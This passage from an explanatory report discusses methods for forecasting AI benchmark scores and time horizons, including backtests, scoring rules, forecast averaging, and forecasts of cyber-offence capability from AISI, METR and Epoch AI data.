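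The fourth measure, an index made from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML allows an AI model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The index also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

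Estimates of how much growth in METR's horizons has sped up vary a lot. Epoch AI's early analysis found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's larger suite, finds that growth became twice as fast, with the doubling time falling from 7 months before 2024 to about 3.5 months after. From the same starting point, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make horizons about four times as long as doubling every 5 months would.

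The trend also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Readers of the post pointed out that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3, and that Opus 4.6, which stood out on the 50% chart, was on a straight line with o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. One reader suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons.

### Drawing one line across a break

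A trend fitted across a break can be too slow or too fast, depending on where the data begin and end. The table uses Epoch AI's ECI values to extend three lines to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with an ECI of 162.5.

| Line | Points a year | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 144 |
| All frontier models, March 2023 to December 2024 | 8.4 | 149 |
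| From Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to o1 (December 2024) | 25.7 | 181 |

The first line misses the break entirely. The second includes the first two frontier reasoning models, but the five older models keep it too flat. The third treats the one-time jump as if it would happen again every few months. (The values available to a forecaster at the time would have differed slightly.)

With enough later data, the error can almost disappear. A single line through all 18 frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 rises by 13.6 points a year, nearly the same as Epoch AI's line for reasoning models. The match is partly a coincidence, because the single line spreads the jump over more than three years, which offsets the slower pace before it.

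The usual remedy is to start the trend after the break, which leaves fewer AI models to estimate it from. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models uses 13 and reaches an ECI of 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next frontier model. The interval allows for errors in the ECI values and for the scatter of AI models around the line, but not for another break. When the line for models without reasoning was extended only to February 2025, the corresponding interval was 130 to 140, but o1 had already reached 142.7 two months earlier.

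### How long will the current pace last?

When several trends fit equally well, a forecaster has to look for reasons outside the trend to choose between them. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect the fast pace to be temporary. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget, but they cannot once it uses a large part. The post predicts a return to 7-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It also predicts that total computing power will grow more slowly after about 2030, when continuing at the current rate would cost trillions of dollars.

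If the doubling time returned to 7 months after two years at 3.5 months, horizons would still be about ten times as long as if it had stayed at 7 months throughout, and AI models would reach each later horizon about two years earlier. The post also describes how progress could instead speed up if AI models become useful enough to accelerate AI research. There is little sign of the slowdown so far. The ECI frontier was still close to its line in June 2026, and the doubling time of roughly 3.6 months reported in November is almost the same as before, although METR had changed its tasks again.

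Alexander also prefers to reason from causes where possible. Airspeed records, for example, rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its limits. The records stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer who understood the last type of engine could have predicted that speed, and an economist could have predicted that nobody would pay for a successor.

For someone who knows nothing about the causes, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is T years old, a common version of the rule gives this chance that it ends within the next x years:

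chance = x/(T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, and it has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

The answer depends heavily on which trend we mean. The faster pace that began with reasoning models was only about 20 months old when Alexander wrote, so the same formula gives a 55% chance that it would slow down or speed up again within two years.

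## Which methods have predicted later scores best?

When several curves fit past scores equally well, a forecaster can look at which methods have predicted later scores best. The limited evidence mostly favours methods that use many benchmarks over a curve fitted to one benchmark's scores and dates. There is much less evidence on which type of curve to use. No published study appears to have compared how well straight lines, S-curves and item response theory (IRT), fitted to the same data, predict the scores of later AI models.

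### How to run a fair backtest

In a backtest, the forecaster fits a curve to the scores from before a cut-off date, predicts the later scores and measures the error. A single cut-off gives only one result, so most forecasters use an expanding window, adding newer scores to the fit and forecasting again. Epoch AI tested its eight curves this way.

Three years of scores allow 13 year-ahead forecasts with monthly cut-offs, starting at the end of the first year. These forecasts are not independent, because neighbouring ones have 11 of their 12 months in common. One surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can therefore make a method look bad a dozen times.

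The forecaster should also use only information that was available at the cut-off. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR didn't publish the model's time horizon until 3 February 2026. If a backtest sorts AI models by release date, a forecast dated December 2025 will use a result that METR had not yet published.

Published results can also change. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Aigazine. After METR corrected its fitting mistake in March 2026, the estimate fell to about 12 hours. New tasks also change the results. Costa compared the horizons of seven AI models that METR had measured on both its old and new task suites. When the logarithm of the new horizon was plotted against that of the old one, the slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that slope, a model with ten times another's horizon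 on the old suite would have about 16 times its horizon on the new one. A correct forecast of growth on the old suite would therefore look too low on the new one.

The errors that matter are those on frontier AI models. Smaller, cheaper models are far more numerous, so a method can predict most models well but frontier models poorly.

A method should also beat a simple baseline, such as assuming the best score will not change. Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 had drawn curves through the two latest leading scores on ARC-AGI-2, 45.1% and 84.6%. The table compares the forecasts with what happened.

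| Method | Forecast for 9 June | Error | Forecast for 17 November | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, capped at 100% | 100% | 10.8 points | 100% | 4.2 points |
| Logistic curve | 98.7% | 9.5 points | 99.96% | 4.2 points |
| No change | 84.6% | 4.6 points | 84.6% | 11.2 points |
| Actual score | 89.2% | – | 95.8% | – |

Both curves fitted the past scores exactly, as they would for any two points. They predicted the June scores less accurately than a forecast of no progress, but the November scores more accurately. A method's ranking can therefore depend on how far ahead the forecast is.

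### Scoring rules

The ranking also depends on how we measure error. We can treat each forecast score as the probability that the AI model solves a task, and penalize the forecast by −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For November, the average penalty per task is 0.33 for the logistic curve and 0.24 for the no-change forecast, so their order reverses. The logistic curve predicted about one failure in 2,500 tasks, but the actual rate was one in 24. The capped line gets an infinite penalty because it gave failure a probability of zero.

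This penalty, the log score, is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The Brier score, which squares the error, is also proper. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that some AI model will pass 90% this year. Stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30, which is worse. Without squaring the error, stating 70% would give 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

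Ranges need a proper scoring rule too, because anyone can be right 90% of the time by giving very wide 90% intervals. A common rule for a 90% interval sets the penalty at the interval's width plus 20 times the distance between the result and the nearest end of the interval, if the result falls outside it. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning gave an interval of 130 to 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and o1 reached 142.7, so the penalty is 10 + 20 × 2.7, or 64. An interval of 125 to 145 would have had a penalty of 20.

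### Forecasting through an intermediate ability

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale and colleagues (February 2025), comes closest to directly comparing forecasting methods. It ran expanding-window backtests of six methods on 38 AI models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The methods predicted benchmark scores from release date or training compute, either directly or by first predicting one of two measures of general ability.

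One of these measures was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. An AI model with a 400-point Elo lead should win about ten votes for every one it loses. The other was a common factor, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between AI models as possible.

For the three routes that began with release date, the errors on frontier models were:

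| Route | Frontier error |
|---|---|
| Date → score | 0.125 |
| Date → Elo → score | 0.095 |
| Date → common factor → score | 0.082 |

An error of 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points. If ability rises by one logit every six months, an error of that size equals about two months of progress near a score of 50%, but about four months if the forecast is 90% and the true score is 82%.

The gain from the intermediate step did not come from a different type of curve. In the Elo route, a straight line relates date t to Elo, and a logistic curve relates Elo to the score:

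Elo = c + dt

score = σ(a·Elo + b)

Substituting the first formula into the second gives σ(adt + ac + b), which is also a logistic curve in time. The indirect methods probably did better because they could also use scores from weaker AI models, which help in estimating how scores rise with ability, though they help little in estimating how fast the frontier advances.

Because every route ended in a logistic curve, the study does not test straight lines against S-curves. It also forecast only short periods, and few of the 38 AI models were at the frontier, so the gap between 0.095 and 0.082 is weak evidence that the common factor predicts better than Elo.

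The paper used the Elo method for its forecasts of the future. The low-elicitation forecast was for a simple, unoptimised agent, and the high-elicitation forecast was based on the best publicly reported scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was 87% by January 2026 and 90% around March, and the low forecast was 54% by January.

The best reported score was 80.9% at the start of 2026 and had not changed by February. The high forecast was therefore about six points too high, which is within the error expected from the backtests. The paper had warned that its forecasts might instead be too low, because they left out recent gains from letting AI models compute for longer.

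Faulty tasks may explain part of the error, since the forecast assumed a ceiling of 100%. If 7% of the tasks were unsolvable, solving 87% of the rest would give a score of 81%. But a forecaster who knew about the lower ceiling would also have adjusted the earlier scores upwards, which would have steepened the curve and restored some of the error.

The RE-Bench forecast is harder to check. It has only a low-elicitation version, because there were no public high-elicitation results to fit. It also predicts an average score, whereas METR records RE-Bench attempts only as passes or fails in its time-horizon work, so METR's results can't be used to check that average. The paper's third forecast, for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, belongs with the forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

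### S-curves fitted to the upper edge of scores

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested S-curves on thousands of openly available AI models from the same leaderboard. They wanted to know the best score that developers could expect to reach with a given amount of training compute. Since a few freak results could distort a curve through the very highest scores, they estimated the level that 98% of AI models with that compute stay below:

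upper edge = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of training compute, y₀ is a floor and y₀ + L is a ceiling. The curve is fitted by minimizing a smoothed version of the pinball loss, a proper scoring rule for percentiles. An AI model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the loss, and one below adds 0.02 times its distance. This 49-to-1 weighting pushes the curve up until only about 2% of AI models lie above it.

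Zhang and colleagues divided the AI models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next. The table gives average results on the later models. The coverage error is the gap between the intended 98% and the share of later models that fell below the edge.

| Shape of the upper edge | Pinball loss (× 1,000) | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 6.23 | 3.6 points |
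| Separate constants for ranges of compute | 5.00 | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve (spline) | 4.92 | 2.4 points |
| S-curve | 4.93 | 2.2 points |

The S-curve's coverage error stayed within two points on four of the six benchmarks, but an upper edge drawn at 100% for every AI model would also be only two points off. The pinball loss is more informative because it penalizes an edge that is higher than necessary. On that measure, the S-curve improves on the single constant by about 21% but on the separate constants by only 1%. Compute clearly helps to predict the upper edge, but the smooth S-shape adds little.

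The study also did not compare these curves with a straight line, which is the comparison that matters most here. Even the spline was passed through a logistic function. Zhang and colleagues tested the curves only on later AI models whose compute was within the range used for fitting. They therefore showed that the relation between compute and scores was fairly stable from one period to the next, but not that an S-curve can predict the scores of larger AI models.

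Mathematics was the main exception. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, too many later AI models scored above the predicted edge. In a separate analysis that included release date, the estimated edge for AI models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. When Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 more AI models, released up to March 2026, the old edges still held on most benchmarks, and mathematics was again the main exception. Evidently, a forecast based on compute alone can be far too low in a field where training methods are improving quickly.

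### Do logits help to predict missing scores?

A forecaster can also test a scale by hiding known scores and trying to predict them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the remaining scores.

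Their main method makes each prediction by adding an overall average, adjustments for the AI model and the benchmark, and a correction based on two factors. It resembles an IRT model with extra abilities. They ran it on several scales and converted the predictions back to ordinary scores. The errors below are percentages of the true score, so an 8% error on a true score of 50% is a miss of four points.

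| Scale used for fitting | Median error |
|---|---|
| Logit | 7.77% |
| Probit | 7.80% |
| Ranks within each benchmark | 8.00% |
| Raw score | 8.25% |
| Square root | 8.95% |
| Logarithm | 9.68% |

Logits helped only a little. The gain was larger in the trials that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used to choose settings, where the median error was 5.20 points with logits and 5.95 with raw scores. Another of their methods, which predicts an AI model's scores from those of similar models, gained almost nothing from logits (7.75% error with logits, 7.83% without), though it left more than a quarter of the hidden scores unpredicted.

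Logits may work because they stretch the scale near both 0% and 100%, as probits do. The logarithm, which did poorly, stretches the scale near 0% but compresses it near 100%. Costa's comparison of MMLU and MMLU-Pro also gave evidence against the logarithm.

The hidden scores also support giving an IRT model two abilities, rather than one or four. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that errors were lowest with two factors and rose with more. One factor tracked general ability, and the other separated types of task.

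A stricter test predicted the scores of 27 AI models, each from some of its own scores and those of models released before it. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one known score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. If an AI model has 25 scores and ten are known, 40% of its errors are automatically zero, and the reported median is roughly the 17th percentile of the errors on the 15 hidden scores. The fall to 2.57 therefore greatly overstates how much ten known scores improve the other predictions.

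Even the stricter test needs some scores from the new AI model, so it cannot forecast scores for a model that does not exist yet. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that predicting a much stronger AI model from weaker ones is a different problem, better suited to methods that relate ability to compute.

GPT-5.5 was also tested on predicting hidden scores from five similar AI models. Its median error was 5.86% when it was given the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 7.89% when it was not. It may have memorized some of the published results. Backtests can therefore overstate how accurately a language model forecasts, because its training data may cover events after the backtest's cut-off.

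### Predicting time horizons before METR measured them

METR often takes weeks or months to publish an AI model's time horizon, so forecasters have tried to predict it from the model's other scores. These predictions are made in advance, which makes them harder to adjust with hindsight than backtests.

In February 2026, one forecaster estimated the horizons of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 from an extended version of the ECI. The method used ten difficult benchmarks to place AI models on one ability scale, then related ability to the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight earlier models. The forecaster lowered the estimates somewhat, suspecting that developers had published their most flattering scores. Aigazine gives the horizons METR first reported for GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6.

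| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's estimate | 8.25 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Average guess of the forecaster's followers | 8.7 hours | 7.9 hours |
| METR's first figure | 6.5 hours | 14.5 hours |

The forecasts were about right for the two AI models together but did not predict the gap between them. The estimates were also unstable. When scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, they changed the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-Bench Pro so much that GPT-5.3-Codex moved ahead of Opus 4.6, whereas METR had Opus 4.6 ahead. Both forecasts for Opus 4.6 lie within METR's interval of 6 to 98 hours, so METR's measurement is too imprecise to test the forecasts well.

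*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* shows why a close fit to past data is weak evidence. It used an index that Anthropic calculates with Epoch AI's method and extra internal benchmarks. A straight line fit the relationship between this index and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. For Claude Mythos Preview, the analysis predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours.

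METR could not check the 50% forecast because it was far above the 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. The 80% horizon it measured was 3 hours 6 minutes, 44% below the forecast. If horizons double every 131 days, that is an error of about three and a half months. An R² near 1 mostly reflects that both quantities rose a lot over the same period, and does not show that the line continues beyond the strongest AI model in the fit.

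The method may not be the only reason for the miss. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up, notes that METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while the index value was for the version Anthropic announced in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. The follow-up also recalculated the forecast after Anthropic cut the evaluations behind its index from 25 to 11, and the predicted horizons for the same model fell to 33.8 and 4.6 hours.

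Extending the trend in horizons alone also went wrong in early 2026. On 14 January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case recent progress was faster. A steady climb from Opus 4.5's 5 hours to 24 hours would have passed 7 hours around the middle of February. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was about twice that, and within weeks Cotra called the forecasts "much too conservative".

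### When the new AI models are stronger than the old ones

Predicting scores hidden at random is easier than forecasting, because the method's data already includes AI models as strong as the ones it has to predict. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It compares methods that estimate an AI model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 10% of the questions, using patterns in other AI models' answers. In one experiment, the methods learned these patterns from only the weakest 50% or 70% of AI models, then predicted the scores of the top 30%.

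When the new AI models were stronger than the old ones, most methods predicted scores less accurately than averaging the results on a random 10% of the questions, which uses no information from other AI models. Only one method did better than the random sample, and the difference was within the margin of error. When the old and new models were similar, the random sample was significantly worse than the methods that the paper recommends. A method based on IRT lost less accuracy than most when it had to predict stronger models, but it still did worse than the random sample. The experiment did not involve dates, but forecasting the frontier also requires predicting stronger models from weaker ones.

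Two other comparisons favour more detailed models of ability, but neither tests forecasts of later scores. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 AI models on 163 tasks. Given an AI model's answers to 16 questions, IRT with several abilities predicted that model's scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error under seven points, better than IRT with one ability or simple averages. But Krumdick and colleagues chose the test models at random, not by date, and left reasoning models out of the main analysis.

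*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) combined two approaches that researchers usually keep apart. Scaling laws predict scores from an AI model's size. Latent factor models, which are closely related to IRT, explain scores by hidden abilities and allow for measurement error. In the combined model, size influences the abilities, which influence the scores. This model predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a scaling-law method did. Again, the test used new benchmarks but not later AI models.

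The backtests that look forward in time each cover only part of the question. Ho and colleagues tested one trend in IRT ability and did not convert it into benchmark scores. Epoch AI's test of eight curves compared steady with accelerating growth in ability, and Pimpale and colleagues used only logistic curves for the last step. A direct comparison would have to fit all three approaches to the scores available at the same cut-off, then test their forecasts on the same benchmarks at both low and high scores, where straight lines and S-curves differ most.

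### Does averaging several forecasts help?

When no method is clearly best, a forecaster can average several. One reason is that the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the separate forecasts minus the variance between them, so it is never larger than that average. Suppose two methods predict 70% and 90% and the result is 78%. Their squared errors are 64 and 144, which average 104, and the variance between the forecasts is 100. The average forecast, 80%, has a squared error of 104 − 100 = 4.

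The average forecast can therefore never have a larger squared error than the mean squared error of the individual methods, though the best single method may still beat it. Averaging helps most when the methods miss in opposite directions. In the ARC-AGI-2 example, the logistic curve was too high and the no-change forecast too low on both dates. Averaging them gives errors of 2.4 points in June and 3.5 in November, compared with 9.5 and 4.2 for the logistic curve alone. This is one benchmark, chosen with the results already known, so it illustrates the benefit but is not strong evidence for it.

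In weather and economic forecasting, averages have often done better than most of the methods that went into them. Evidence from AI benchmarks is less direct. Zeng and Papailiopoulos average ten runs of their main method from different random starting points, but this removes only the effect of the starting point, because all ten runs make the same assumptions. Some of their other methods combine separate predictions from several related benchmarks or AI models, and these were among the most accurate when they could make a prediction. Neither approach tests an average of different curves extended into the future.

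The forecaster also has to decide what to average. In the earlier example of a score that rises from 10% to 20% in a year, the five curves reach 90% after 4.1 to 8.6 years. The average of those times is 6.4 years and the median is 5.8. If the forecaster instead averages the predicted scores at each date, the average score reaches 90% after 6.7 years. If one of the curves levels off below 90%, the forecaster can't average the times but can still use the median.

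Equal weights are a sensible default when averaging forecasts, because with only a few independent test periods, weights based on past accuracy mostly reward methods that were lucky. Forecasts given as probabilities can be averaged too. If three methods give an 80%, 60% and 10% chance of reaching a score by some date, the combined forecast is 50%. This keeps the disagreement between the methods in the forecast, which a single average date would hide.

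Averaging cannot correct an error that all the methods share. Both the long-run trend and Cotra's faster version of it were too slow for early 2026, so any average of the two was also too slow.

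## How much does the choice change forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

Cyber offence has the fullest record of any dangerous capability, and progress there has mostly been faster than forecast. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, estimated that the length of hacking task these models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. This revision alone moves the forecast in the worked example below by 16 months. By spring 2026, the newest models were doing better than either trend predicted.

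### Why these forecasts are hard

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into a company's network. The hardest tasks are few because experts have to build them by hand. AISI sorts its short cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks for historical comparisons: 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices (one to three years' experience), 19 for practitioners (three to ten years) and only eight for experts. An AI model that fails all eight expert tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 31% on tasks at that level, at 95% confidence.

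Scores on the hardest tasks also tend to stay near 0% for a long time and then rise quickly. While every score is zero, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no AI model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The choice of curve matters most for forecasts of reliable success, which safety thresholds often require. In the earlier example of a score that rises from 10% to 20% in a year, the five curves reach 50% within 18 months of each other but reach 99% up to ten years apart. AISI's main measure uses a success rate of 80%, but an attacker may need a much lower one. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts without being detected, a 20% chance per attempt gives an 89% chance of at least one success.

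A forecast that predicts a dangerous capability too late leaves safeguards unready, while one that predicts it too early wastes effort. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that missing a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm.

This affects which date to plan for. Suppose each month of being late costs k times as much as each month of being ready too early, and let F be the probability that the capability arrives before the planned date. Moving the date back by a month saves one unit of cost with probability 1−F and adds k units with probability F. The best date balances the two, so kF = 1−F, which gives:

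F = 1/(1+k)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, safeguards should be ready by the date that has a 10% chance of being too late. The median date, which most forecasts emphasise, is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

### The Cybench forecast and what happened

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. In each challenge, the solver has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast Cybench scores with their Elo method, which was the second most accurate in their backtest.

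| | Simple agent | Best public set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Date of reaching 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The 95% interval for the December 2026 date ran from April 2026 to April 2029. If the early half of that forecast follows a bell curve, a planner who wanted only a 10% chance of being late would have aimed to be ready by July 2026.

Even the forecast date in July was too late. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, gives single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AI models therefore passed 90% about ten months before the central forecast and two months before the start of its 95% interval.

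The outcome is slightly less certain for two reasons. First, Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of technical constraints. A model that solved all 35 would score between 87.5% and 100% on the full set, and would fall below 90% only if it failed all five missing challenges. Second, the sources disagree about Opus 4.6. AI World describes its result as roughly 100% on pass@30, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. That is a much easier standard, since a model with a 15% chance per attempt would solve 99% of challenges. But the notes also list 96% on single attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which predates Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview scored 100% in April.

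A different curve would not have fixed the forecast. Going from 66% to 90% in 11 months on a logistic curve means gaining about 0.14 logits a month. A straight line with the same slope in January 2026 would gain 3.1 percentage points a month and reach 90% around September. That would remove only about three months of the ten-month error.

Elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model, probably affects these forecasts more than the choice of curve does. Pimpale and colleagues noted that their two Cybench forecasts, one of them for simple agents, were close together, likely because few people had tried to get high scores on the benchmark. TakeOverBench, which collects scores on skills relevant to an AI takeover, lists Cybench scores of 38% for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The simple-agent forecast was 55% in January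 2026, so if those scores came from simple set-ups, a model reached that score only about four months earlier than forecast.

Combining the two sets of scores would be misleading. Scores rose from 38% for Opus 4.1 to 89% for Opus 4.5, a gain of 2.6 logits in under four months, but an unknown part of that gain comes from the change of set-up. Reasoning models also improved faster than the older models that supplied most of the forecast's data, a risk Pimpale and colleagues had pointed out.

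### Eight months or 4.7 months

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also measures time horizons, using METR's approach on AISI's own short cyber tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

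Suppose a government wants to know when AI models will reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, or one working day. Eight hours is 30 times 16 minutes, so the horizon has to double log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 times.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 39 months | January 2029 |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 23 months | September 2027 |

Both forecasts assume exponential growth, so the 16-month gap comes from the fitted growth rates, not the type of curve. Part of the gap may come from the starting dates. The faster estimate uses AI models released since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The slower one seems to go back further, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it alongside results from early 2023 to mid-2025. The report gives eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so using it as a central estimate would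 already have given too late a date.

The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts the eight-hour date between June and October 2027. The starting point is another source of error, because AISI describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier at its release. If the best AI model's horizon was 32 minutes at that time, each date would be one doubling time earlier.

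Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 greatly exceeded both trends. On the faster trend, the horizon would have been about 40 minutes on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six, and always solved the last one too when AISI removed the token limit.

### Why six tasks do not fix a horizon

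The evidence is too weak to conclude that AI models reached the eight-hour horizon in spring 2026, about 16 months ahead of the faster forecast. A model that solves six out of six tasks could have a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that length, at 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 80%, it would have to solve 14 different tasks in a row. Repeating the same six adds little evidence, because repeated attempts at one task usually have the same result.

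The six tasks are even weaker evidence of how long the horizon might be. Suppose each takes a person ten hours and the slope of the success curve is 1. The table shows the chance of solving all six for three possible 80% horizons.

| 80% horizon | Success on a ten-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 62% | 5% |
| 8 hours | 76% | 20% |
| 64 hours | 96% | 79% |

A perfect result is only four times as likely with a 64-hour horizon as with an eight-hour one, but those horizons are three doublings apart, which is 14 months of progress at the faster rate and two years at the slower. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI cannot tell how quickly the newest models' success rates would fall on longer tasks. It also has few human completion times for the six longest tasks.

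Using many benchmarks together gives a less dramatic result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one ability scale and found a roughly linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI could still measure the gap partly because it included newer benchmarks that the best AI models had not saturated. It also corrected for impossible tasks. ExploitGym tests whether AI models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allowed the required attack. Epoch AI therefore set the ceiling at 65%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 62%. Any ceiling of 50% or more led to similar results.

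Most of these benchmarks measure how well AI models exploit known flaws. The best models had saturated every public benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding new flaws in source code, so the seven-month lead may not apply to that skill.

### Other estimates of the cyber trend

Two studies from outside government give further estimates. Sean Peters's June 2025 study, summarised in *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best AI models. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research tested AI models on 291 tasks and enlisted ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

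The last column of the table shows how long a 30-fold increase in the horizon would take, as in the eight-hour example.

| Estimate | AI models covered | Doubling time | 30-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Since 2019 | 5 months | 25 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 48 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 28 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Apparently since 2023 | 8 months | 39 months |
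| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 23 months |

The estimates for recent AI models are fairly close, at 4.7 and 5.7 months. But the two long-run estimates from Peters and Lyptus differ by a factor of two, even though both start in 2019 and come from overlapping groups of researchers. Peters explains in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that grants for a move into AI safety research led to the founding of Lyptus and to its study.

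The horizons differ even more. In mid-2025, Peters measured a horizon of six minutes at 50% success, while AISI's figure was over an hour. At five months per doubling, a six-minute horizon would reach three hours in mid-2027, but Lyptus measured about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in February 2026.

Much of that difference probably comes from the tests. Peters gave each AI model one attempt per task and at most 25 actions on the longer ones, and estimated most human times with help from an AI model. For Cybench, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each challenge. These elite teams are fast, so the tasks look shorter and the horizon is lower. The smaller model o4-mini also scored a longer horizon than o3, which Peters attributes to chance. With data this noisy, the doubling time is more useful than the horizon, but forecasting a date requires both.

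### More tokens can look like months of progress

AISI caps its horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest AI models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The capped results understate what the models can do.

Lyptus found that raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Without any change to the model, the horizon grew by 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated.

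AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that success rates rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, the success rate rises from 5% with two million tokens to 30% with 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at 5.4 points each. Like any linear trend in scores, this one must flatten before it reaches 100%.

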